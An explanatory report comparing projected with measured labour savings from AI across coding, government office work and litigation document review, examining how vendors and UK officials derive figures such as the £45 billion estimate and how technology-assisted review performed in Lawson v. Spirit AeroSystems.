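# Projected and Realised Labour Savings from AI in Document Review, Translation, Claims Processing and Coding

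## What is being projected, and what would count as the saving arriving?

Companies that sell AI, officials who buy it and researchers who study it often predict how much working time it will save. In 2025 OpenAI announced that leading AI models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than human experts. As Lijo points out in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the accompanying paper put the speedup for GPT-5 at only 1.12 to 1.39 times after including the time an expert needs to review each output and redo the failures.

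The announcement and the paper do not contradict each other, because the larger figure covers the minutes the model runs and the smaller one covers the model and the expert together. Many disputes about AI and labour similarly involve figures that count different things, in document review for lawsuits, translation, claims processing and software coding as well as in government trials of office assistants. An ex ante estimate, or projection, is a figure for labour savings stated before a tool is in ordinary use. The realised saving is the reduction in labour measured in real work, against what would have happened without the tool. Comparing the two requires knowing what each figure counts.

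### Four quantities that share a name

A task is one step of work, and a workflow is the whole chain of steps, including checking, that produces a finished result. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) use the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. If an AI system drafts the report in half the time, the data scientist saves time on that task. The time saved on the workflow is the total reduction across all five steps, which may be much smaller, or even negative if the data scientist has to go back and repair the analysis because of the draft.

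Faster work does not necessarily save the employer money. *The Government Efficiency Framework*, the UK Treasury's rules for departments, gives the example of ten staff who answer 100 customer queries an hour until a new IT system lets them answer 150. The Treasury classes this gain as "non-cash releasing" because the department's output rises but its spending does not fall. If the department had kept to 100 queries and cut its budget, the same improvement would have been a cashable saving, meaning one that lowers spending. The framework treats the difference as a choice by management, so measuring the software cannot show in advance which kind of gain will result.

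Official totals can mix cash-releasing and non-cash-releasing savings. *Government efficiencies and savings (2022/23)* (2025), a technical note on savings by the UK government's central functions, adds the two together. Another UK announcement, *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, converts almost an hour a day into 28 working days a year. This is a saving in coders' time, and the trial did not measure whether it reduced the wage bill.

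### Time saved and speed gained

Some projections give the share of hours no longer needed, others the extra output per hour. The conversion is:

saving = 1 − 1/(1 + speed increase)

A worker who is 50% faster finishes an hour's work in 40 minutes (60/1.5), which saves a third of the time. Someone 66% faster saves about 40% of the time, and someone 100% faster saves half. Conversely, a 60% time saving is a 150% increase in speed.

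The gap between a speed increase and the equivalent time saving widens as the numbers grow, because a time saving cannot exceed 100% and a speed increase has no limit. Going from 10 times to 100 times as fast raises the time saving only from 90% to 99%. Expressed as a time saving, the figure in OpenAI's announcement is 99%, and the figure in its paper is between 11% and 28%.

Careful researchers also mix these terms. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) use "speedup" for a change in completion time and acknowledge in a footnote that this is "a mild abuse of language".

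### From a task to a workflow

A short chain of factors links the saving on a task to the saving on the workflow:

workflow saving = (share of the work affected × share of uses that succeed × time saved per use) − checking and rework

Each term is a share, and the last is a share of the hours the whole workflow took before. Rework means time spent repairing or redoing output that failed the check or failed later.

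A hypothetical team spends 100 hours a week answering letters. Drafting takes 30 of those hours, and the rest goes on reading the letters, looking up files, making decisions and getting replies approved. An AI tool cuts drafting time by 60% when its draft is usable, which is 70% of the time. The gross saving is 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.60, or 12.6% of the team's hours. Staff spend 3 hours a week reading all the drafts and another 2 fixing mistakes found later, so the net saving is 7.6%. A seller could truthfully advertise that drafting is two and a half times as fast when the draft is usable, but the team as a whole answers about 8% more letters per hour.

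The example also shows that using a tool for more of the workflow can save about as much time as making one step instantaneous. If drafting became instantaneous and nothing else changed, the workflow saving would rise to 16%. If the tool stayed the same but was also used for 30 hours of the reading and looking up, with the same success rate and twice the checking and rework, the saving would be 15.2%.

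Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, the part of a job that a tool does not speed up limits the improvement in the whole. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in chip design, gives an example in which one stage becomes 20 times faster but the whole process becomes only 1.235 times faster. Because that stage took a fifth of the original time, even infinite speed there would make the whole no more than 1.25 times faster. The paper adds that this ceiling no longer applies once AI also speeds up specification, debugging or verification, because the affected share of the work grows.

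The chain formula is a simplification because its terms depend on one another. Demirer and colleagues point out that if a person checks only the end of a run of AI steps, the run needs just one check, however long it is. In their example, checking a report takes the same effort whether AI wrote only the report or also ran the analysis behind it, although the longer run is more likely to fail. Steps suited to AI are therefore more valuable when they are adjacent than when they are scattered between human ones. Their data fit this pattern. Among workflows with the same share of steps open to AI, AI carried out fewer of those steps where they were more dispersed. A projection that only adds up the suitable steps will not capture this effect.

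AI might also reduce the hours of labour an insurer spends on each claim but lengthen the time its customers wait. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose AI drafts need review and sometimes come back for time-consuming repairs. Labour falls only if review time plus expected repair time is less than the time needed to do the work by hand. Even then, waits can grow, because they depend on how much job lengths vary as well as on the average length, and a few very long repairs can delay every job behind them.

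### Ways of measuring the outcome

The easiest evidence to collect is self-report, a worker's own estimate of the time saved. It can cover any kind of work, including work that leaves no electronic trace, but people judge their time with AI badly. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20% when it had raised it by 19%. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar error in people who had not yet done the work. One group predicted how long small tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and other people then did them. The predicted saving was 55.7 seconds, but the actual saving was 7.5 seconds, too small to distinguish from chance. The predictions were about right for unaided work but half the true time for work with AI. None of the tasks needed more than five minutes, so the size of the error may not carry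 over to a day's work. Practice did not correct the error, since people in a further experiment who had just used AI misjudged its savings more.

Across the research on coding assistants, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) likewise finds that perceived results are more positive than objective ones. But surveys do not always report large savings. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) puts the reduction at 3.8% of working time among people who had used the technology in the previous week, with about half of them near zero, and at 1.4% across the whole workforce. Both figures are shares of all working time, including hours when people weren't using the tool.

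Diaries rely less on memory because they ask for an entry on each task. In the UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff with Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, recorded their uses of it for a week, giving the time each took and a guess at the time without it. The evaluators then counted the time as a loss if the worker had discarded the output or had done the task only because the tool was there. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6. Observed sessions cast doubt on even the lower figure, because Copilot users took 25 minutes over a data exercise that others finished in under 21, and scored lower for accuracy. Only 11 people took part in those sessions, which is too few to settle the matter. The diaries also have a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people measured differ from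 those left out. Volunteers held about 70% of the licences but wrote 82% of the diaries.

Software logs don't rely on memory or guesswork, and they can cover thousands of people, but they record activity, which is a poor measure of labour saved. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said their productivity had risen, while logs showed that AI users both typed and deleted more than non-users, which could mean that they got more done or that they discarded more of their work. Counts of finished items can also mislead. Becker and colleagues note that AI can lead programmers to write longer code that does the same thing, or to split one job into several "pull requests" (sets of changes submitted for review). *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that studies using logs or subscription records found increases in accepted pull requests ranging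 from a few percent to over 60%, but these percentages can't be converted directly into hours.

A randomised controlled trial assigns the tool to people or tasks at random. The groups then differ on average only in whether they have the tool, so a difference in their hours is good evidence that the tool caused it. Trials of AI are fairly easy to arrange, because an employer can switch access on and off. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests randomising access itself, the date of access, or encouragement to use the tool.

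Trials also have limits. Many use short, artificial tasks, and timing usually stops when the worker hands over the result, before late errors surface. Small trials can detect only large effects. Lijo calculates that a design with 16 programmers and 246 tasks can reliably detect a change of about 25%, and that detecting a 10% change would need about 1,350 tasks and correspondingly more programmers. The result also depends on which average is used. If a tool lengthens a 10-minute job to 15 minutes and shortens a 100-minute job to 70, averaging the two ratios gives a 10% slowdown, yet total hours fall by 23%. Lijo recommends comparing total hours, since that is what an employer wants to know.

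Before-and-after comparisons cover whole organisations under real conditions, which few trials do. But their results also reflect anything else that changed in the same months, such as staffing, demand or other software. To reduce this problem, evaluators can subtract the change in a comparison group without the tool from the change among users.

Establishing a saving requires an audit of the work and an audit of the accounts. An audit of the work checks the finished product for errors, preferably without the auditor knowing who had the tool. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, is satisfied and finishes in 6. Measured by time alone, the second analyst has saved far more, and only an audit of the briefs would show that the second one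 still contains the wrong figures. An audit of the accounts checks whether money was saved. The Treasury's framework requires savings to be net of costs, to recur, to leave performance unharmed and to be verifiable by an impartial third party. Even with these demanding tests, the auditor has to compare actual spending with an estimate of what it would otherwise have been.

### The missing comparison

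That estimate is the counterfactual, the number of hours the work would have taken without the tool, and it is the hard part of every method above. Nobody can do the same piece of work twice under equal conditions, because the second time they already know the answer. The estimate must therefore come from a worker's guess, another group's hours, or last year's records.

Sometimes nobody would have done the work at all without AI. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, generating an image appeared to save 1.5 hours. After the evaluators allowed for unused images and for images that staff made only because they had Copilot, the average was a loss of half an hour. Workers without AI also usually have other tools. Programmers barred from AI in the trial by Becker and colleagues kept their search engines. A measured saving is therefore always relative to a particular set of older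 tools.

Records from before the tool was introduced would help, but they are often missing. The government's evaluation guidance warns that baselines are difficult to set where AI makes a new activity possible or replaces judgement, and that AI projects can change faster than evaluators can measure the starting point. Baselines for costs are also difficult to set. If fewer people than forecast apply for a service, its costs fall without any gain in efficiency, and the Treasury does not allow a department to count the difference as an efficiency saving.

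### When a projection can be judged

A projection can be tested if someone independent of the forecaster later measures the same task, using the same measure, at a stated date. If the task or measure is different, the projected and measured savings may differ and both be correct. Without a date, a disappointing result shows only that the saving has not arrived yet, and it is unclear which version of a tool the forecast was about, since the tools change every few months. Independence matters because the result depends heavily on choices that are easy to make in one's own favour, such as when to stop timing or whose hours to leave out.

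Few pairs of projection and outcome meet all four conditions, and the OpenAI pair does not. Its two figures cover the same tasks but measure different things. OpenAI produced both figures, and it calculated the lower one from review times and success rates rather than observing hours in a workplace. The pair is good evidence that model speed overstates the saving in a workflow with full review, but it cannot show how much labour any employer saved.

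## How do vendors and officials arrive at their figures?

Most published projections of labour savings come from one of five methods. An analyst can rerun a finished job with software, interview customers, rate how much of each task AI could do, multiply a daily saving per worker by the size of the workforce, or have an AI model estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. Some estimates, including the UK government's figure of £45 billion a year in public sector savings, combine methods.

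### Replaying a finished job

In a replay, an analyst runs software on a job that people have already completed and counts the hours it would have saved them. OpenAI used a version of this method to compare its models with human experts, and the software company Equivio used it on a finished document review.

Suppose lawyers once spent 2,000 hours reading 100,000 documents for a lawsuit and marked 5,000 of them as relevant. An analyst gives the software a sample of those decisions, and it ranks the whole collection by likely relevance. If 95% of the relevant documents fall in the top 30,000, the lawyers could have skipped the other 70,000, and the analyst credits the software with saving 1,400 hours.

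A replay uses real material and can take the human hours from time records, so it avoids the memory errors found in surveys. But the analyst already knows the answers, while lawyers in a live case cannot see that they passed 95% at document 30,000. They have to sample the remaining documents and may read well beyond that point. The 1,400-hour saving applies to a team that knows exactly when to stop and whose earlier decisions were all correct.

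### The commissioned business case

Forrester, a research and consulting firm, produces "Total Economic Impact" studies for technology companies. For a study of Microsoft's Copilot in the public sector, Forrester (2024) talked to Microsoft staff and Forrester analysts, then interviewed and surveyed customers, and used the answers to build a model of costs, benefits, flexibility and risk. In these studies, Forrester applies the model to a "composite organisation", an invented customer with features taken from the real ones.

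In another study for Microsoft, Forrester (2025) estimated that its composite firm would get $36.8 million in benefits over three years at a cost of $17.1 million, for a net gain of $19.7 million and a return on investment of 116%. That return is sensitive to what customers reported. If the benefits were half as large, it would be about 8%.

Forrester's method depends on customers correctly estimating their own gains from AI, which people do badly, and on the reader's organisation resembling theirs. The interviewees probably also under-represent firms that tried the product and gave it up. Forrester does, however, subtract costs and adjust for risk, which many projections do not.

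Publicity for a study can also leave out the word "projected". Microsoft's South African business sponsored the TimesLIVE article *Native Microsoft 365 Copilot drove up to 353% return on investment* (2024). The Forrester study behind it has "Projected" in its title and models low, medium and high outcomes for small firms. The headline reports the top of that range in the past tense.

### Rating tasks for exposure

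Exposure scoring starts from job descriptions. In the UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), a guide to writing business cases, officials identify the roles that a tool would affect, decide which tasks in those roles AI could automate or assist, estimate the time staff now spend on those tasks, and price the time saved at average salaries. To help them rate tasks, the Government Digital Service (GDS) offers a method in which a language model scores each task between 0 and 1.

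Suppose a clerk costs £30,000 a year and spends 40% of the time on data entry. If data entry has an exposure score of 0.5 and the analyst reads that as half the time saved, the clerk's exposure is worth £6,000 a year, or £6 million for a thousand such clerks. The score is a judgement made from a written description, without observing the clerk's work, and a score of 0.5 need not mean that half the hours are saved. The steps in the guide also include no deduction for checking the output, although the guide does tell officials to test lower rates of adoption and time saved.

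The Tony Blair Institute has published several estimates of this kind for the UK public sector. According to *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (Dunton, 2024), the institute estimated that AI could save about 20% of workforce time, worth £10 billion a year by the end of that parliament and £34 billion by the end of the next. In a companion paper, the institute accepted, with unusual candour, that around 1.15 million jobs would go. The time saved reduces spending only if the pay bill falls.

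Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025) reconstructs the simpler calculation behind another of the Institute's figures, £40 billion a year. The Institute and Faculty, an AI company, appear to have started from £176 billion a year of spending on public sector staff, put the gross saving at £58 billion and then subtracted development costs. The gross saving is 33% of the staff bill, equivalent to a third of all public employees' time.

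Economists use a similar method for whole economies, usually with an extra term for adoption. The consultancy BCG builds on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu and others. For each sector, BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology* multiplies the gain in worker productivity by the share of tasks exposed to AI and by the expected rise in the share of firms using it. With hypothetical values of 30%, 40% and 25%, the product is 3%. Without the adoption term, it would be 12%. Because the terms are multiplied, an error in any one of them changes the product in the same proportion. Using its own inputs, BCG arrives at an estimate of between £400 billion and £1 trillion for the UK over a decade.

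Exposure scores also go out of date. In the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce*, the main figures reflect what AI could do at the time of writing, and a separate scenario adds a further 1% of workers' time each year as the technology improves. An old score can therefore be too low for current tools, even if it was too high when it was made.

### Multiplying the minutes

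Vendors and officials turn a daily saving per person into a national figure by multiplying the minutes saved per day by the number of staff, their working days and their pay. Civil servants in a Copilot trial reported saving 26 minutes a day, which the UK government converted into nearly two working weeks a year each, or 1,130 people's working years across 20,000 staff. Even this short calculation leaves room for choice, since 1,130 years is 5.65% of the group's working time, which is closer to two and a half weeks per person than to two.

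Verdict, a technology news site, used staff pay to value the 1,130 years saved at about £50 million. It valued the same saving across the whole civil service at £1.25 billion to £1.5 billion, against roughly £140 million a year for licences at list price. It also pointed out that none of the £50 million was cashable.

The method assumes that staff outside the trial would save as much time as those in it, and that each minute saved is worth its full wage, even when the minutes are too scattered to use. The costs are also easy to leave out. In the House of Commons letter *AI efficiencies* (2026), the chair of the Public Accounts Committee asked the head of the Cabinet Office whether the government had allowed for licences, training, maintenance and cyber security.

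Multiplication can also hide a simple error. The government's benefits framework equates one productivity gain of £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, or £1,000 an hour. UKAuthority's *Tony Blair Institute bangs drum for AI in local government* reports an estimate for a single council of a million hours worth £30 million, or £30 an hour. The government's hours figure is probably the wrong one. Spread over about half a million civil servants, 5.2 million hours is only ten hours a year each, whereas £5.2 billion is about a quarter of the pay bill that the framework's other figures imply.

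### Asking the model how long the work would have taken

For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Anthropic had its AI model, Claude, estimate how long a person would have needed to do the task in each conversation without AI. The company compared that estimate with the time the person and Claude took together. According to Anthropic's *Economic Research* page, AI reduced task time by 80% on average across 100,000 conversations.

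The method covers far more kinds of work than any trial could. Anthropic compared the model's estimates with people's estimates and with tracked times on a set of software tasks, and found their accuracy promising. It also acknowledged that the model has no information about the user's expertise or working methods.

A conversation with Claude does not record all the work that goes into a task. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*, an article by the AI consultancy Gend, puts the typical task at 1.4 hours by hand, so an 80% saving leaves about 17 minutes. If the user then spent 20 minutes checking the result outside the conversation, the saving would be 56%. Users also presumably bring Claude the work they expect it to do well, so the 80% saving does not apply to all their work.

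Anthropic extrapolated from these savings to estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. It later allowed for tasks that Claude does not complete reliably, and Gend reports that this reduced the estimate to about 1.0 point. The correction applies to the economy-wide figure, and Gend advises readers to treat the 80% as an upper limit.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says* introduces a further error by restating the time saving as work done "80% faster", which would save only 44% of the time.

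### Where the £45 billion came from

In its *State of digital government review*, presented to Parliament in January 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote that "full potential digitisation" of public services could achieve over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, or 4–7% of public spending. The review does not include the calculation.

A breakdown followed in a parliamentary answer that April, which Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) reproduces. Automating routine tasks accounts for £36 billion, moving services online for £4 billion and reducing fraud for £6 billion. (The rounded parts add up to £46 billion.)

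Officials reached the £36 billion by analysing 350,000 public sector roles using civil service data, then applying the savings to the wider public workforce, as the minister Kanishka Narayan explained in a 2025 written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*. In scoring tasks, they classed as routine 62% of the work of administrative assistants, the most junior grade, and 48% of the work of executive officers, according to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*.

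DSIT then assumed that technology could do all of the routine work, according to the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in its *Oral evidence* (2025). Fudzilla's *UK's £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025) adds that the department assumed technology could also do 10% of the non-routine work. At the hearing, Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, said he did not know what a routine task was and doubted that the government did.

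Narayan attributed the whole £36 billion, about 80% of the total, to AI, but the analysis behind the figure does not support so definite a claim. According to the department's methodology note, quoted by Verdict, officials considered only how routine the tasks were, not whether existing AI could do them. In the April answer, the same £36 billion was described only as the gain from automating routine tasks. Some of that gain may not require AI. For example, DSIT's review describes caseworkers who retype online Pension Credit applications into several old computer systems, and connecting those systems could make the retyping unnecessary.

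Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that the estimate grew out of earlier work by the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a government unit. Ministers regarded £36 billion as the conservative end of a range that reached £72 billion, and they gave no date for achieving it. The range may explain why the review gives 4–7% of spending for what looks like a single sum. Replacing £36 billion with £72 billion raises the total from £46 billion to £82 billion, a ratio close to 4 to 7.

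The Tony Blair Institute's £40 billion does not independently corroborate the government's figure, because Connected by Data's reconstruction shows that the Institute also drew on a CDDO estimate. Google's *AI could be the key to unlocking a more efficient UK public sector* gives a third figure of similar size, up to £38 billion a year by 2030, based on research that Google commissioned, including a survey of 415 public sector workers.

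GDS has since rated tasks against the abilities of current AI tools, which the older analysis did not do. It used a language model to score 1.5 million tasks from 200,000 civil service job descriptions, and found potential savings of £6.3 billion a year. Of this, £1.1 billion (17%) is a potential cost reduction and the rest is staff time. The estimate covers only the civil service, so it does not replace the £45 billion figure.

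### "Potential" as a defence

Vendors and officials can fairly reply that they never issued a forecast. DSIT wrote that the savings "could be achieved". When a member of Parliament asked why the £45 billion was missing from the 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets, the Treasury minister Darren Jones described it as "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits" (Jones, 2025, *Public Sector*). An estimate of potential is useful because it shows where to look for savings, and it is not wrong merely because nobody has achieved them yet.

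Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, similarly told the committee that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess", Computer Weekly reports. She expected some easy early gains, followed by many projects that might each take a year and a half to save 1%.

This defence leaves the figure without a date, however, so it cannot support a budget. Davies told the committee that the efficiency plans departments published with the Spending Review add up to £8 billion or £9 billion, which he considered much more reasonable. He thought £45 billion of better services for the same money was more achievable than £45 billion of cuts, which would require large reductions in staff or capital spending.

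The defence also holds only while the figure is quoted with its label, and the UK government dropped the label before the review was published. In a press release announcing the review, it told the public that taxpayer-funded services "are missing out on £45 billion in productivity savings". This statement omitted the condition of full digitisation and changed "savings and productivity benefits" to "productivity savings". The government added that the sum would more than pay for every primary school in the country for a year, although the review had not determined how much of the £45 billion was cash. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called it a "£45bn jackpot".

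In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed hype as one of four barriers to digital government. *Rewiring the state* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of the Committee's report, gives the unsupported £45 billion claims as the example.

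## Did software cut the labour of reviewing documents for litigation?

Projections about document review are old enough to compare with court records of the hours lawyers later billed. During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The side receiving the demand searches its emails, spreadsheets and presentations, and lawyers read what the search returns. They decide whether each document is responsive (covered by the demand) and whether it is privileged (one they may withhold, typically a lawyer's confidential advice). They may also have to mark trade secrets and other confidential material.

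In *Where the Money Goes* (2012), the research organisation RAND examined 57 cases at eight very large companies. Review typically accounted for 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents, processing for 19% and collection for 8%. The companies picked their own cases, so these shares may not hold for litigation in general. RAND saw little room to make the reading itself cheaper, so large savings would have to come from reading fewer documents. Rates for contract lawyers, the temporary staff who do much of the first reading, had probably stopped falling. The fastest pace anyone claimed for unaided reading, 100 documents an hour, already left a lawyer only 36 seconds for each document.

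### How the software ranks documents

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is software that learns from lawyers' decisions and ranks documents by likely relevance. Lawyers first mark a sample of documents as relevant or not. The software then scores the remaining documents using the words and other features that distinguish the two groups, and people read the highest-ranked documents first. With older tools, known as TAR 1.0, lawyers finish training the software before applying it to the whole collection. TAR 2.0 tools learn from each new decision and re-rank the unread documents as the review continues.

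The team stops when the ranking yields few new relevant documents. It then estimates its recall, the share of all relevant documents it has found, by reviewing a random sample of the whole collection. If the sample contains 100 relevant documents and the team had already found 80 of them, recall is about 80%, give or take 8 percentage points.

The amount of reading depends on the recall target and on how rare relevant documents are. The table gives a hypothetical example with 100,000 documents and a tool that ranks well but imperfectly. (It assumes that the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents form two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart.)

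| Recall target | Share of irrelevant documents people must read | Total to read if 5% are relevant | Total to read if 1% are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7% | 10,150 (2.9 per relevant document found) | 7,630 (10.9) |
| 80% | 12% | 15,400 (3.9) | 12,680 (15.9) |
| 90% | 24% | 27,300 (6.1) | 24,660 (27.4) |
| 95% | 36% | 38,950 (8.2) | 36,590 (38.5) |

Raising the target from 70% to 90% means reviewers must read about 17,000 more documents in each collection. In the collection where 5% of documents are relevant, they find 1,000 more relevant documents, or one for every 17 extra documents read. Where 1% are relevant, they find 200 more, or one for every 85.

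The recall test also requires more reading when relevant documents are rare. A random sample needs about 2,000 documents to include 100 relevant ones if 5% of the collection is relevant, and about 10,000 if 1% is. In the 1% collection, the test would therefore require more reading than the review took to reach 70% recall.

### The projections

The figures most favourable to TAR come from an annual research exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams answered mock legal requests using 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, analysed five of these reviews. On average, people read only 1.9% of the collection, which the paper describes as a fifty-fold saving over reading everything.

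Software did not reduce the quality of review. The assisted reviews found 76.7% of the relevant documents on average, against an estimated 59.3% for people reading the whole collection, although this difference could be due to chance. Precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant, showed a clearer gain, at 84.7% with software and 31.7% without.

However, the fifty-fold saving is measured in documents, and only one of the two teams, the University of Waterloo, gave its hours. It spent about 118 hours on four requests, and its reviewers took three seconds per document for most of the documents. The other team, the e-discovery company H5, declined to give its hours. The teams had to judge only whether documents were responsive, not whether they were privileged. Grossman and Cormack also chose these two teams from eleven because they seemed most likely to show that software could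 beat manual review, and Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry. The results remained statistically significant after correcting for that choice. They are good evidence of what expert teams could do, but a law firm buying the software could not assume that it would do as well.

RAND cited a projection by the vendor Equivio, whose replay of a finished review suggested that predictive coding, another name for this kind of software, would have saved about 80% of lawyers' review time. The projection left out Equivio's fees, and the saving would change with the score at which lawyers stopped reading.

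RAND acknowledged both limits and wrote that it was too early to estimate savings confidently, but it thought the technology would probably meet its target of cutting review spending by three-quarters. If an 80% cut in hours lowered review spending by the same proportion, the total cost of production would fall by 58% (0.73 × 0.80). A vendor's fee equal to 15% of the original total would reduce that saving to 43%. None of the eight companies was using predictive coding for review, so RAND had no outcome to compare with the projection.

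There was better evidence that software could match human accuracy, partly because human reviewers were so inconsistent. RAND describes an experiment in which seven teams of lawyers with the same instructions reviewed the same 28,000 documents, grouped into families. The share of families they marked as responsive ranged from 23% to 54%. Prism Legal's *Software v. Humans in Doc Review* reports an Equivio study in which an expert looked at 190 documents on which the software and the human team had disagreed, and sided with the software on 147. Equivio was testing its own product, and the study covered only disputed documents, but the result suggests that lawyers were wrong to treat human review as the standard of accuracy.

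### Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems

A lawsuit in Kansas documents a real review in unusual detail because the two sides fought over the bill. Larry Lawson, the former chief executive of the aircraft-parts maker Spirit AeroSystems, sued after the company stopped his retirement payments. Spirit said he had broken an agreement not to work with competitors when he advised an investor in Arconic, another parts maker. Lawson estimated that $39 million to $53 million was at stake, and much of the case depended on whether the two companies' businesses overlapped.

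According to the federal district court in Kansas's June 2020 order in *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems, Inc*, Lawson first asked Spirit to search the files of 69 people and their assistants. The court limited him to ten people. Spirit then named eleven employees who were likely to have relevant files, but Lawson chose only three of them, added seven other people and supplied 803 search terms. In a sample of the results, 7.8% of documents were responsive. The court then limited him to 25 terms. The new search still returned about 322,000 documents, and only 5.1% of a sample were responsive.

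Spirit wanted to abandon the collection and keep interviewing employees and gathering the files they identified. This method had already produced about 4,700 documents. Lawson wanted technology-assisted review (TAR). Spirit's vendor, Legility, began the work in September 2019 with a TAR 2.0 tool, and Spirit planned to stop at 65% recall. In January 2020 it reported 68.5%. Lawson thought this was too low, and Spirit continued until it reached 85%. Only 3.3% of the collection was responsive. Lawson then demanded the remaining documents but would not pay the estimated $40,000 to review and produce them, and the court denied the demand.

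The court ordered Lawson to pay for the technology-assisted review because he had insisted on it after it became disproportionate to the needs of the case. He owed about $850,000, which according to the law firm Sidley's summary included $450,000 for the vendor, $304,000 in legal fees and $94,000 for the legal work of claiming the money.

The push to raise recall from 68.5% to 85% probably explains little of this bill. In its October 2020 order setting the amount, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas noted that Legility's team did its first reading in October and November 2019. The parties argued over recall the following January, and Spirit finished handing over documents five days after the hearing.

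A larger part of the overrun came from checking. In October 2019 Spirit forecast that Legility's review team would cost $150,000 to $300,000, and it cost about $215,000. Spirit also forecast $40,000 to $60,000 for its law firms to direct the work and check the documents before release. It later claimed about $226,000 for this, nearly four times the top of the range, even though fewer documents were responsive than it had expected.

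The files came from senior executives and included more than 2,000 privileged documents and material that might fall under arms-export rules. Spirit therefore used experienced lawyers for the second reading, at an average of roughly $300 an hour. Legility charged $55 an hour for most of the first reading, near the middle of the $40 to $65 range that the court cited from a 2011 article. RAND had correctly expected that rate to fall little further.

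### The tool or the request?

Lawson blamed the choice of tool. An expert from H5, by then his e-discovery vendor, said TAR 1.0 would have been cheaper because lawyers could train it on 12,000 documents and then read a smaller set. Spirit's vendor replied that the training alone would cost $96,000 at outside lawyers' rates. The expert also said H5 could have done the whole review for $209,000, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas pointed out in *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems, Inc* (2021) that this figure excluded privilege review. H5 had not proposed TAR 1.0 when it took part in talks before the review began.

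The tool seems to have worked reasonably well. Contract lawyers read 76,802 of the 322,524 documents, or 24%, in 2,970.5 hours. At the same pace, reading everything would have taken about 12,500 hours. Ranking therefore saved about 76% of the first reading, close to the 80% in Equivio's replay.

But 24% is more than twelve times the share people read in the Enron exercise. Relevant documents were even rarer in most of the Enron requests, so their rarity cannot explain the gap. The higher recall target explains some of it, but the wording of the request probably matters more. One of the Enron requests was about fantasy football, which has its own vocabulary. Lawson's was about the business of an aircraft-parts maker, and Spirit's lawyers told the court that "every document is related to the business". Software that ranks documents by content has difficulty picking out the relevant ones when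 they closely resemble the rest.

The breadth of the request also explains why the review achieved so little. Of the 95 exhibits Lawson attached to his motion for judgment without a trial, only one came from the TAR documents, and he used it only to show when he began to think about retiring. When he argued on appeal that the review had found some useful evidence, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas replied that a few useful finds did not make the search proportionate. Lawson won at trial in 2021, but the Tenth Circuit reversed that result in 2023 and upheld the loss of his stock awards in 2025 (*Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems, Inc*, 2025).

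The court's conclusion that Lawson was at fault therefore seems right. Better software might have reduced the reading further, but asking for fewer documents would have saved the most labour.

### Savings against what?

In this case, TAR saved about 9,500 hours of first reading compared with reading the whole collection. But it added about 4,400 hours compared with not reviewing the collection at all, as Spirit had proposed. The 4,400 hours include the second reading, supervision and project management, but not the law firms' work on motions or on the log of privileged documents.

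Vendors usually measure the savings from technology-assisted review (TAR) against reading every document by hand, although few parties to a large case could afford to do that. Grossman and Cormack quote guidance from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, that the profession lacks the time and resources to review massive collections by hand. Lawyers were already using search terms and choosing whose files to search before TAR arrived, so they would never have done much of the reading that vendors count as saved.

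The share of documents that reviewers read can differ severalfold depending on which total it is measured against, and a vendor could truthfully advertise any of the resulting figures. Spirit's reviewers read 24% of the documents that the search terms returned, 6% of the 1.2 million left after Spirit removed duplicates, and 4% of the 1.8 million it originally collected.

Relativity's *Legility Culls 1.8 Million Documents to 10,000 in 1 Weekend*, a customer story from the software's maker, measures the reduction from the widest starting point, the full document collection. It reports that reviewers read 2.5% of the 1.8 million documents, or about 45,000. But a law firm had already run a keyword search that left only tens of thousands to review, so this older technique may account for most of the reduction.

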